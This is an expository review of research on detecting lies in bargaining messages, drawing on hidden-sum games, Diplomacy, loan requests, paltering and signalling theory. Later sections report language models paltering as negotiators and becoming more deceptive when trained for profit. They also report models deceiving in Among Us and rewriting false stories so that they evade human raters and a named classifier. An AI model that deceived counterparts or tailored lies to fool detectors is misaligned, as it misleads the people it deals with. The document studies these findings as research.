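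The reasons about the money can be understood as persuasion. The receiver can't see the total, so a liar who claims to have received only 4 dollars has to make that figure believable, and a short story about where the money came from helps. An omitter has a motive to avoid the subject. But the cue is closely tied to this game, because the sender's lie is about the money received. A bicycle seller who lies about the condition of the brakes might give no extra details about where the bicycle came from.

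Senders in the 2014 study also gave more justifications when the receiver was suspicious. This fits the strategic view's prediction that deceivers give more reasons when doubted, but the result covers senders in general. The justifications might also have caused the suspicion, if a sender who keeps explaining makes the receiver uneasy. In either case, an honest seller facing a distrustful buyer may give more reasons, just as a liar would. A buyer who wants to use the number of reasons as a cue should probably count only those given before any sign of doubt.

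### Appeals to fairness

Claims that an offer is fair seem to indicate honesty, the opposite of details about the money. In the 2016 experiment, honest senders were more likely than liars to say their offer was fair, perhaps because more of them had made a fair offer. A liar who claims to have received 4 dollars and offers 2 could also say "That's fair," but that would be a second false statement. Rogers and colleagues found that car sellers preferred to avoid outright falsehoods, and the same preference might discourage liars from claiming fairness, although the bargaining experiments did not test that explanation.

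In a 2014 study, receivers judged honesty more accurately in conversations where the sender appealed to fairness. A fairness claim might give receivers something useful to think about, such as what total the offer is supposed to be half of. But truth bias, the tendency to believe what people say, could produce the same result without any skill. Suppose receivers believe 70% of senders whatever they say, two thirds of senders are honest, and a third of senders claim to be fair. If 80% of those who claim fairness are honest, compared with 60% of the rest, receivers will be right 62% of the time when they hear a fairness claim and 54% of the time when they don't. They would seem better at detecting lies only because more of the senders who claim fairness are honest.

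In the 2016 experiment, the receivers' questions were unrelated to whether they detected deception. A receiver who asks "How much did you get?" gives the sender a chance to lie about the total and cannot check the answer.

### Whether content holds up better than small words

In these games, the content of what people said seemed to separate lies from truths more consistently than small words such as pronouns did. The evidence is limited because it comes from one group of collaborators and concerns one kind of secret. It also doesn't support the simpler rule that liars give more reasons. Liars gave more of some kinds of reasons and fewer of others, so counting details about the money together with claims of fairness could hide both differences.

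Research on omissions outside bargaining also supports content cues, but they point in a different direction. Vrij and colleagues asked 152 people to follow a man through a town and then describe what he had done. He met one person in a shopping centre and another in a park. The researchers asked 51 participants to report everything, 52 to leave out the meeting in the park, and 49 to leave out both meetings. Participants who convinced the interviewer would enter a draw for up to £150. The researchers compared only the parts of the walk that all participants described truthfully.

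Honest participants mentioned more complications than either group of liars. Complications are details that make a story less tidy, such as having to borrow a friend's phone after forgetting one's own. The difference appeared both in the passages next to the omitted meetings and in the rest of the account, although Vrij and colleagues had thought that people who left out a lot might compensate by saying more about everything else. The liars were also more likely to say they had tried to keep their story simple. Four earlier experiments, by much the same researchers, also found more complications in honest accounts, so this cue has replicated better than any pronoun in the hidden-sum game.

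Yet in that game, extra detail about the money was a sign of lying, while here extra complications were a sign of honesty. The two results are compatible because a liar in the game had to make a false figure believable, while the people describing the walk only had to avoid mentioning a meeting. The researchers also told the interviewees to leave something out, and played them a recording of a very detailed account to encourage them to say more. A seller writing a 56-word chat message has little room for complications, and no one has asked for any. Knowing only that "details matter" would therefore not help a buyer decide whether to trust a detailed message.

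The size of the differences matters as much as their direction. Suppose 30% of senders lie, and half of the liars and a third of the honest senders explain where the money came from. If a receiver distrusted everyone who gave such an explanation, about 39% of the people they distrusted would be liars. That is better than the 30% they would get by distrusting people at random, but most of the people they distrusted would still be honest.

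## Can lies be picked out of real negotiation messages?

In the hidden-sum game, every sender has the same secret, and about a third or more of them deceive the receiver. Real negotiation messages are harder to judge. Most are honest, many are only a sentence long, and negotiators decide when to lie and about what. Researchers rarely have such messages with the lies marked. The closest substitute so far is Diplomacy, a board game whose players bargain in writing and often break their promises.

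### What players write before they betray an ally

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 cities called supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players first talk, mostly in private pairs, and then everyone's orders take effect at once. There are no dice, and the larger force wins each battle. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies matter a great deal, but players can break a promise of support.

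Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, collected 249 online games containing about 145,000 messages. A season of play lasted nine days on average, so players had as much time to compose a message as a seller has to draft an email. Using the recorded orders, the researchers counted two players as friends if they repeatedly supported each other over at least three seasons, and counted a betrayal if the friendship then ended in hostile moves. They matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length that lasted, and analysed only messages sent before the last friendly act.

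Betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in lasting friendships. Guilt should have made them less positive, but the online daters who left out gloomy words behaved similarly. Betrayers also used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did, perhaps because they knew the alliance had no future. As the attack approached, betrayers became less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests.

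A classifier that used these and similar cues correctly predicted whether a friendship would end in betrayal about 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting that it would last. A second classifier, trained to pick out the last season before the break (14% of the seasons), scored an F1 of 0.31. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25.

Niculae and colleagues point out that the victims had missed the signs. But their choice of cases guarantees this, because a player who saw an attack coming and struck first would not appear as a victim. The comparison therefore can't show that the classifier detects the signs better than experienced players do.

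A betrayal is also not the same as a lie. A player who attacks an ally in the autumn may have meant every friendly word in the spring, so the cues would reflect a cooling relationship. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI system Cicero, separates lies from broken commitments for this reason. A player who breaks a promise and then falsely claims to have mistyped the order has done both. Some of the best players mislead others without saying anything untrue, like the palterers in the experiments by Rogers and colleagues.

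### Lies that the players marked themselves

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) recorded 12 games in which players marked whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they believed each message they received. The senders' own labels are better evidence of lying than a fact-checker's verdict. Players marked 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies, though some may have forgotten to mark a lie. *PU-Lie* (2025) compares seven detection models on these games, and the best one treats the unmarked messages as a mixture of truths and lies.

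Many of the lies contain nothing that would look suspicious out of context. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted them by keyword, which is a crude method. They found 286 that mentioned moves such as supporting or attacking, 28 that professed trust or friendship, 27 that made excuses and 24 that claimed uncertainty. Another 459 fitted none of these groups. One player lied by writing "I can settle for survival. Deal." and another by writing "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry." Both messages are very short, and an honest player could have sent either.

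Longer texts give a program more to work with. The party game Mafia secretly and randomly assigns some players to a minority that tries to get the others voted out. De Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, collected 685 games from an internet forum and combined each player's messages in a game into one text. Because the roles were random, the deceivers were not a different kind of person from the other players, and both sides had to persuade others.

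De Ruiter and Kachergis trained a classifier on cues from earlier deception research and a numerical summary of each text's vocabulary. It gave a deceiver a higher score than an honest player in 68% of pairs when texts had at least 5,000 words, and in 59% when they had at least 50. If the scores follow a bell curve and the two groups are the same size, these results correspond to about 63% and 56% accuracy. Even with the 50-word minimum, texts averaged nearly 4,000 words, far more than most buyers receive from a seller.

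Simple rules didn't carry over well even within this forum. One member found that new players who began by greeting everyone were more likely to be Mafia. De Ruiter and Kachergis could not repeat the result in the games they studied, where most players were experienced and these greetings were rarer.

### Why rare lies defeat a fairly good detector

Suppose a detector is right 67% of the time on both lies and truths, as was the formula that Hancock and colleagues fitted to their text chats. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, roughly the rate in Diplomacy, the detector flags about 34 lies and 314 honest messages, so about nine in ten flags are wrong. If 300 are lies, it flags 201 lies and 231 honest messages, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

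If r is the base rate and a is the accuracy on both kinds of message, the precision is

precision = ra / (ra + (1 − r)(1 − a))

The table gives the share of flagged messages that would be lies at several levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy on lies and truths | 5% of messages are lies | 30% of messages are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 7% | 37% |
| 67% | 10% | 47% |
| 74% | 13% | 55% |
| 95% | 50% | 89% |

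When 5% of messages are lies, a detector must be right 95% of the time for half of its flags to be correct. Nothing in the research on wording comes close to that. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of work on programs that classify statements as true or deceptive, in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. The programs' average accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of truths and lies, was 74.4%. Methods in which trained people score the content of a statement reach about 70%, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

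The average is probably too high for negotiation messages. Forty-two percent of the reports were about detecting fake reviews, and a quarter of all reports used the hotel-review collections in which the honest and fake texts came from different sources. Only 36 reports used statements that someone could check against the facts. Models also scored about 5 percentage points lower when researchers tested them on a different collection from the one used in training.

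The programs also did poorly in practice when lies or truths were rare. When either made up 90% of a collection, the programs were right 83.6% of the time on average, while always guessing the more common kind would have been right 90% of the time.

A detector can still be useful if it flags only the messages it rates most likely to be lies. It will then wrongly flag few honest people, but it will also miss most of the lies. How well this works depends on whether any messages contain strong enough evidence of lying.

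### Checking the offer as well as the wording

Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for that evidence in what each player stood to gain. In one of their examples, Austria offered to support another player's move into Kiel in return for support into Bulgaria, but never supported the move into Kiel. A player who lies in this way needs the recipient to make a particular move, so the researchers estimated who would benefit if the recipient agreed.

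Their system first translates each message into a formal notation that records who is to do what. From this it extracts a proposal, made up of the move the sender wants from the recipient and the move the sender promises to make. The researchers then use the part of Cicero that estimates how well a player will do in the rest of the game if two players make a given pair of moves. R is this estimate for the recipient and S is the estimate for the sender. In the brackets, the recipient's move comes first and the sender's second.

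bait = R(follow, keep promise) − R(own plan, keep promise)

switch = R(follow, keep promise) − R(follow, betray)

edge = S(follow, betray) − S(own plan, betray)

The bait is how much the recipient gains by accepting the proposal if the sender is honest. The switch is how much the recipient loses if the sender is lying. The edge is how much a lying sender gains from the recipient's acceptance. Cicero also supplies a likely plan for the recipient to compare with the proposal.

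The same analysis applies to the bicycle seller's offer. Suppose the seller writes, "Send me 100 today and I'll hold it for you until Friday at 750." The bicycle is worth 850 to the buyer, so an honest deal leaves the buyer 100 better off. Another bicycle in town would leave the buyer 40 better off, so the bait is 60. If the seller disappears with the deposit and the other bicycle has gone by then, the buyer is 100 worse off, so the switch is 200. A dishonest seller can sell the bicycle to someone else either way but keeps the extra 100 only if the buyer pays the deposit, so the edge is 100. All three numbers would be the same if the seller were honest. They measure the temptation to cheat and the buyer's exposure, so they are a reason to look more closely at the offer, but they don't show that the seller will cheat.

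In the last step, a small neural network combines the three values with a numerical summary of the message's wording from the language model BERT, and classifies the message as deceptive or not. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model. They used Llama in two ways. In one, they asked it directly whether the sender was being deceptive. In the other, they had it compare the sender's proposed moves with the moves Cicero predicted, and flagged the message if at least half of the proposed moves conflicted.

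| Method | Messages flagged | Lies among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three values plus wording | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 25 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Llama, judging directly | 455 | 43 | 0.095 | 0.55 |
| Llama, comparing moves | 34 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Flagging messages at random would have given a precision of 0.08, so Llama's direct judgments were barely better than chance. It flagged 55% of the lies but also 45% of the honest messages. The researchers' system wrongly flagged only one honest message in 920. In that message, Germany promised not to interfere with Russia's move. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking the promise, but it kept its word.

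Lies were more common in this test (8%) than in the full set of games (4.9%). At the lower rate, the researchers' system would still have a precision of about 92% if its error rates stayed the same. A more serious limitation is that the system made only 20 flags, 19 of them correct, so its true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%.

The system was also less precise in a second test, on a large collection of games with both human players and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those flags correct. Comparing moves with Llama gave a precision of 28%. The reviewers checked whether the sender's orders matched the sender's proposal, so they were looking for broken commitments and would have counted a player who sincerely changed plans as deceptive.

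The results suggest, but don't prove, that a proposal's incentives can reveal more than its wording. The researchers' system used the wording as well as the three values, and the comparison doesn't include a version without the values. Llama also had more than the wording, since it received the state of the board and Cicero's predicted moves. A fairer test would train the same network twice, once on the wording alone and once on the values alone.

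Of the 61 lies that the system missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could extract. For those messages, the neural network had to rely on wording, which was not enough to identify the lies. Many lies in ordinary bargaining also contain no proposal, such as "I paid 900 for it" or an excuse for a late reply.

The method also needs a model that can put a value on every possible move. Cicero had learned to do this for a game with fixed rules and a public board. A buyer doesn't know what the seller would gain by lying, because that depends on facts the seller is hiding, such as what the bicycle cost and how many other buyers have called. But the buyer can ask rough versions of the same questions, and the answers don't depend on how the seller writes.

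### Language models as judges of a conversation

Large language models could in principle do better than word counts because they take in the whole conversation, including what each side wants. But in Wongkamjan and colleagues' experiment, Llama tended to treat a mismatch between a promise and a predicted move as a lie, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves. It also misread some orders. In one case, France truthfully said it was supporting an ally's move. Cicero predicted that a French army in Munich would stay where it was, but Llama interpreted this as an attack on Germany that contradicted France's message.

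Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best current models, so its mistakes are poor evidence of how they would perform. Stronger models should at least misread fewer orders. It is less clear whether they would also recognise lies, because a conversation often contains no evidence of them. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), a study in which language models use their own feedback to get better at detecting lies, includes a Diplomacy example. France tells England that Germany wanted France to attack England. According to the commentary, this is a lie because France itself wanted to attack. Nothing in the quoted conversation reveals that, and an honest France could have sent the same message.

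Across written statements more generally, larger models have not brought the gains researchers hoped for. In Loconte and colleagues' review, smaller language models trained further on examples of lies were about 3.5 percentage points more accurate than traditional statistical methods, while large language models, mostly used with written instructions, were about 1 point less accurate. Only 12 reports tested large language models, and the search for reports ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover the newest systems. Most of the texts were not conversations.

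The models can mistake lies for truth or truth for lies. Given plain instructions, the models in Velutharambath and colleagues' experiments called most of the persuasive texts truthful, while Llama called nearly half of the Diplomacy messages lies. A buyer who asked a language model whether to trust a seller would need to know which error it tends to make in that kind of conversation before giving its answer much weight.

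### Promises with money behind them

Promises are easier to study than lies about the past, since researchers can see whether the sender kept them. *Promises and lies* (Chen and Houser, 2016) used a game in which one player could send another a handwritten note before the recipient decided whether to trust them. A trusted sender could then share the gains or take everything. Without a note, 24% of recipients trusted the other player, compared with 52% to 68% when notes were allowed, depending on the version of the game.

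Chen and Houser showed 80 of these notes to 93 students, who were paid for judging them correctly. The students regarded 62 as promises, of which the senders had kept 36 and broken 26. The broken promises mentioned money more often than the kept ones (58% against 19%) and used "we", "us" or "let's" more often (58% against 22%). They were also longer, at 18 words against 13, but this difference was only marginally significant. When all the cues were considered together, only mentioning money still predicted a broken promise.

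Mentioning money is one of the stronger cues in any of the bargaining research. Of the 22 promises that mentioned money, 15 (68%) were broken, compared with 42% of all promises. The students didn't use this cue. They expected senders to keep 71% of the promises that mentioned money, but senders kept only 32%. They also trusted longer promises more, although these were no more likely to be kept. Across all promises, the students were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing.

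The cue comes from only 62 notes, and Chen and Houser tested several other cues on the same notes, so it could easily be weaker in a new sample. They suggest that talking about money puts people in a businesslike and more selfish frame of mind. Senders who planned to take everything may also have tried harder to make the offer attractive, as the strategic view predicts. Either way, the cue would be hard to use when buying a bicycle, because nearly every message about a sale mentions money. Some senders who broke a promise may also have meant it when they wrote it.

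The students did better at separating promises from empty talk. Senders who made a promise cooperated 58% of the time, compared with 33% for those who wrote something vaguer. So it seems worth noticing whether the writer of a note commits to anything, and evidence from situations with much larger stakes suggests the same.

In the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a sum of money. They share it if both split and get nothing if both steal. If only one steals, that contestant takes it all. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, put the average stake at more than $20,000. Turmunkh and colleagues (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, classified contestants' statements to each other by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'll split if I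 can trust you" adds a condition, while "Nobody wants to go home with nothing" only implies a promise.

Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to cooperate. Turmunkh and colleagues propose that people who dislike lying but intend to steal choose words they can later defend as true, which is close to paltering. The cue depends on the meaning of a statement, so a word count would miss most of it. It is also imperfect, because careful people attach conditions to promises they mean to keep. A seller who writes "I can hold it until Friday if nothing comes up" may be honest about an uncertain week.

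The meaning of a promise also depends on whether senders compete. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues gave senders $10 to share with a receiver, who first decided whether to play. Every sender used the same sentence, "If you decide to play with me, I will give you x dollars," and chose only the number. Each receiver heard from one sender in one version and from two competing senders in the other.

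Competition raised the average promise from about $4.80 to between $5.20 and $5.90, depending on the group of participants, but senders did not give significantly more. Receivers did not expect more, and they were about as willing to play as without competition. With one sender, promises of $6 were rare, and more than half of those who made them gave nothing. With two senders, fewer than a fifth of the $6 promises were followed by the sender giving nothing, and senders who promised $6 gave about as much on average as those who promised $5. Casella and colleagues conclude that under competition "6 is the new 5", and that both sides understand the higher number as a sign of fair intentions.

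The result for a single sender is based on only a few promises of $6. If it holds, the same words could be a warning sign when there is one seller but ordinary sales talk when two compete. Casella and colleagues also doubt that an inflated promise counts as deception if nobody takes it literally, and bluffs raise the same problem. A buyer with quotes from several shops should probably expect each to promise a little more than it will deliver, and compare the offers on that basis.

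## Can a speaker use the same cues to seem trustworthy?

When senders in the promise experiments competed for a receiver, they promised more without giving significantly more. Speakers may also be able to use trusted wording without being more trustworthy. A seller who knows that buyers trust "I paid 900" more than "It cost 900" can write "I paid 900".

### Why a free cue should stop working

Economists call an action a signal if it lets others infer something they can't see, such as whether a seller is honest. A signal separates honest people from dishonest ones only if dishonest people find it harder or more expensive to produce, because otherwise they copy it.

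Suppose that 300 of 1,000 bicycle sellers lie about what they paid, and that 60% of honest sellers write "I paid" but only 40% of liars do. The phrase then comes from 420 honest sellers and 120 liars, so 78% of the sellers who use it are honest, compared with 70% of all sellers. If the liars learn about the cue and use the phrase as often as honest sellers do, 180 of them write it, and the figure falls back to 70%. If 90% of the liars use it, the figure drops to 61%, and the phrase becomes a reason for suspicion.

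If h is the share of honest messages that contain the cue and l is the share of lies that contain it, then

odds of honesty after seeing the cue = odds before × h / l

In the example, the odds start at 7 to 3 and rise to 3.5 to 1. Copying raises l towards h, and when the two are equal, the cue doesn't change the buyer's odds.

Whether liars will copy a cue depends on how much they gain and how hard or risky it is to fake. A seller who lies to get 850 instead of 750 gains 100, and changing "It cost" to "I paid" takes a second. A shop receipt for 900 is harder to fake, because a liar has to forge it while an honest seller only has to find it. Offering to let a mechanic inspect the brakes is easy for a seller whose brakes are good, but a seller whose brakes are bad may lose the sale. Buyers can keep trusting signals like the receipt and the inspection offer even when everyone knows about them.

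The argument doesn't apply if liars are unaware of the cue. Toma and Hancock relied on this when they wrote that liars don't know which words give them away. But liars can learn the cues, and both buyers and sellers can read Voss and Raz's book. Liars might also know about a cue and still be unable to control it, which is plausible for pronouns in fast conversation but much less so in a typed message.

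The argument also fails for claims that a buyer can check. They could phone the shop to check "I bought it at the shop on Mill Road in March", but they can't check "I fell in love with it the moment I saw it". Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) note in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* that earlier research found liars prefer details that others can't easily check. This cue depends on the risk of being checked, so a liar who expects nobody to call the shop has no reason to avoid naming it.

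There is some indirect evidence that liars use pronouns to persuade. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, reviewed research on deceptive writing and found five studies that linked it to frequent use of first-person pronouns and four that linked it to infrequent use. They suggest that liars face opposite pressures, because "I" makes a story more convincing but is harder to use when the writer hasn't had the experience. The split between studies would be expected if some liars added "I" on purpose, but it doesn't show that any of them did.

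### What readers take for honesty

To seem trustworthy, a liar only needs to write in the way readers associate with honesty, which may differ from how honest people write. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, by the psychologists Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, gives each cue two correlations, one with lying and one with being judged a liar. For the amount of detail in a message, these were −0.20 and −0.37, respectively. Judges were right that liars give less detail, but they gave detail more weight than it would deserve as their only guide. A liar who adds detail may therefore gain more trust than the detail justifies.

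People are also poor at reporting which cues they use. In a survey of 58 countries, avoiding eye contact was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. But in the actual judgments Hartwig and Bond reviewed, eye contact was only weakly related to whether people thought someone was lying (−0.15). People were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). An honest seller who writes "I think it was 900, maybe a bit less" may therefore arouse suspicion, even though Hauch's review found tentative words slightly more often in true statements.

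The cues that made people suspicious overlapped heavily with the cues that liars actually showed, with a correlation of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. This overlap helps people catch liars, but it also helps the liars, who presumably share the same intuitions about what to hide. The evidence covers 66 cues, many of which people could see or hear, so it doesn't show that anyone accurately senses how often liars write "I".

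Some cues seem to affect trust without being related to honesty, such as the length of promises in Chen and Houser's experiment. A sender who noticed this could have gained trust by writing a longer promise.

### Loan requests and fundraising pages

Loan requests show which wording strangers trust when their own money is at stake. On the American website Prosper, borrowers explained why they wanted a loan, and members of the public decided whether to fund it. *Peer to Peer Lending* (Larrimore, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) used LIWC to analyse 213,510 of these requests from 2005 to 2008. Borrowers received nothing unless lenders offered the whole amount, so the researchers treated full funding as a sign that lenders trusted the borrower.

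Descriptions were more likely to attract funding if they were longer, used more concrete language, and included more words about numbers and money. The researchers measured concreteness partly by counting articles and prepositions. Humanising details, such as mentions of family or religion, were associated with less funding, as were justifications, which the researchers measured by counting causal words.

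Larrimore and colleagues had predicted the result for justifications. They argued that explaining how a borrower got into difficulty doesn't show that the borrower can repay, and may suggest more excuses to come. But borrowers who have been in difficulty also have more to explain, so causal words may be a sign of riskier borrowers. Lenders could see some of that difficulty, because Prosper showed them each borrower's credit grade and debt-to-income ratio, taken from a credit report. The study therefore can't show that a given borrower would have done better by using fewer causal words.

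The result seems to conflict with an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in which people were more likely to agree to a request that came with a justification. According to Larrimore and colleagues, the decision in that experiment needed little thought, whereas lenders risk money, so they have good reason to consider whether an explanation is convincing. Someone about to spend 850 on a bicycle is more like the lender. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that negotiators can persuade people just by adding a reason. Neither study tested whether the reasons were true.

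Length seems to help sellers too. Larrimore and colleagues cite research on eBay in which listings with longer descriptions tended to get more bids and higher selling prices. A longer description may answer more of a buyer's questions, but someone selling a bad bicycle can also write a long one.

Funding shows what lenders believed, but repayment is a better test of whether they were right. *Backers Beware* (Lee, Shafqat and Kim, 2022) describes a study by Gao and co-workers of a similar lending site. Borrowers were often more likely to default if their applications contained more spelling and grammar mistakes, and less objective information and detail about time and place. Prosper's lenders may therefore have been right to favour concrete descriptions. But an honest borrower can default after losing a job, and spelling mistakes may reflect a borrower's schooling. Borrowers can also remove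 those mistakes with a spellchecker.

Rice Business' *Online personas can influence whether you get a loan* reports a study by Michal Herzenstein, Scott Sonenshein and Utpal Dholakia of a year of Prosper loans. Borrowers presented themselves as trustworthy, successful or hard-working, among other things, and the researchers argued that such claims influenced lenders even when nobody could verify them. Under the signalling argument, lenders should ignore these claims, because a dishonest borrower can make them as easily as an honest one. The article adds that borrowers' beliefs about themselves seemed to shape their later choices, so the claims may have been somewhat informative.

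Pronouns are hard to interpret even within one person's fundraising page. Lee and colleagues compared 102 confirmed or suspected scams on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter with 150 projects that had delivered what they promised. Scammers' use of pronouns differed, and sometimes reversed, between the project description, the later updates and the comments. A formula using 17 of 157 candidate features told scams from honest projects with 87.3% accuracy. Only two of the 17 came from the project description, while 11 came from the updates and comments, which the researchers had also read to decide which projects were scams. With only the information available at launch, when backers decide whether to trust a project, accuracy fell to 70.2%. Calling every project honest would have been right about 60% of the time.

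### Rewriting a false story

Loan and fundraising data can't show whether anyone faked a cue on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues tested deliberate faking directly, using 505 autobiographical stories. The writers of 243 had described something that had recently happened to them, while the writers of the other 262 had read a short summary of someone else's experience and invented a story around it. GPT-4-turbo, a large language model, then rewrote the invented stories to make them seem true.

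People who rated the truthfulness of the original stories did no better than chance. Other raters scored only how detailed each story was, a method that had worked well in earlier research. They scored the true stories 0.30 standard deviations higher than the lies, enough to classify about 56% of the stories correctly. After a simple rewrite by GPT-4-turbo, this gap was no longer significant, and the people who rated truthfulness found the lies more truthful than the true stories. When the researchers also told GPT-4-turbo which kinds of details liars tend to use, both groups of raters performed at chance.

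Computer classifiers were harder to fool with rewrites meant for people. After the simple rewrite, the accuracy of one trained language model fell from 78% to 71%, and a classifier that used only word frequencies stayed at 64%. In a second study, the researchers therefore gave a newer model, GPT-4o, information about the judge it had to fool, which was either people rating the amount of detail or the word-frequency classifier. The table shows the results, with the gap for people in standard deviations.

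| Judge | Original lies | Rewritten for this judge | Rewritten for the other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rating detail (gap between truths and lies) | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Word-frequency classifier (accuracy) | 64% | 51% | 63% |

Each disguise worked only on its intended judge. This supports the signalling argument, because a cue lost its value once the deceiver knew about it but kept some value otherwise. The test favoured the deceiver in one respect, because GPT-4o received the classifier's most important words and its score for each story, while a seller rarely knows what a buyer is looking for. But if the buyer follows a popular rule such as "liars avoid 'I'", the seller can easily know it too.

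The rewritten stories also kept their meaning. A separate group of 244 people rated how realistically each story followed from its summary. The rewrites scored 3.83 and 3.85 out of 5, about the same as the original lies (3.89). In 2019, Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that automatic methods could not reliably change a text's style while preserving its meaning. They were mainly discussing ways to hide an author's identity, but the newer models seem to have largely solved this problem.

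Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared people with the language model Llama 3.3. Each participant received one story from the same collection and tried to reverse a classifier's verdict on it without changing the meaning, making either a lie seem true or a truth seem false. After each of up to ten attempts, both people and the model received the new verdict and the classifier's confidence in it. The researchers analysed attempts by 223 people and 278 runs of Llama. In a further test, Llama paraphrased each story once, with instructions that didn't mention deception.

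| Rewriter | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3, first attempt | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3, one plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

People changed the stories as deception research would predict. To make a lie seem true, they used relatively more words for sights and other sensations and fewer for thinking, and they did the reverse to make a truth seem false. Pfründer and colleagues think people already had these intuitions and did not simply learn them from the feedback. That would weaken the claim that cues are safe from manipulation because liars don't know about them. But the researchers tested only one classifier, so people may have found its particular weaknesses rather than general signs of lying.

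The plain paraphrase may matter more for everyday messages. After Llama reworded the stories with no instruction to deceive, the classifier labeled about a third of the lies as true. Part of this effect is probably statistical, because the researchers used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so almost any change would tend to lower its confidence. Still, the classifier hardly ever labeled true stories as lies after a paraphrase. If honest and dishonest sellers both polish their messages with a language model, a classifier of this kind would tend to label them all honest, even if nobody meant to fake a cue.

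The stories were long, averaging nearly 280 words, and the writers were not negotiating. A liar would have less to disguise in a short message about a bicycle.

### AI negotiators

When the speaker is a language model, the guilt and mental effort behind the involuntary view may be missing. A model need not feel guilty about writing a false sentence, and its true price limit is usually in its prompt. Calling the sentence a lie is also awkward, because it is unclear whether a model has beliefs. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, treat words such as "lying" as metaphors when applied to models, and compare what a model writes with the price limit they gave it.

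In their simulations, a buyer and a seller, both language models, haggled for up to six rounds over goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each round, both sent a message and a price, and they made a deal if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask. In some versions, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only the range containing its opponent's limit. Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against its own interest.

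Five ready-made models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were the informed side, where 1 means misleading but technically true. This is close to the definition of paltering. In one negotiation, a seller with a true limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The misleading messages did not bring better deals. The uninformed side received 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, mainly because it opened with extreme offers while the informed side conceded more.

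The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for profit, and it became more deceptive. Training it as a seller raised its prices by 35% to 47% of the gap between the two sides' limits and lowered its honesty score by 0.44 to 0.72 points, from a starting score of about 2. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the gap and honesty by about 0.35 points.

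In one example the researchers give, a version trained in both roles sent nearly the same bland, friendly messages as the untrained model, but its offers went past the other side's limit. A reader who looked only at the wording could have missed the change, though other conversations may have differed more. The honesty scores also depend on the judge. When three models judged the same negotiations, GPT-5.2 rated about 3% of sellers as outright liars, GLM 5.2 about 13% and Claude Fable 5 about 25%. In the only human check, one of the researchers scored 20 negotiations.

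AI players in a game of hidden roles also showed little sign of giving the extra reasons that human liars gave in the hidden-sum game. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with the language model Llama 3.2 playing every role. Most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a spaceship, while one or more impostors secretly kill them. At meetings, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whom to eject.

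About 98% of the players' statements were directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Factual claims, including denials and explanations, made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates'. Of the statements classed as deceptive, 91% were vague or noncommittal, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," and only 2% were outright falsehoods.

By the formula at the start of this section, a factual claim raises the chance that the speaker is the impostor from 14% to 36% in a game with one impostor and six crewmates who all speak equally often. But impostors make such a claim in fewer than one statement in 50, so a player who waited for one would usually learn nothing. The cue is also unreliable because another language model, Gemini, classified the statements, and it gave the same label in all three runs for only 41% of them.

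Vague statements were more common in games where players ejected more people. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, much as senders in Van Swol and Braun's 2014 experiment gave more justifications to suspicious receivers. But games with more ejections may also last longer and so contain more talk of every kind. Neither the type of deception nor the number of words per statement predicted which side won. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and a stronger model might lie more often or more effectively.

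### Whether the words changed the deal

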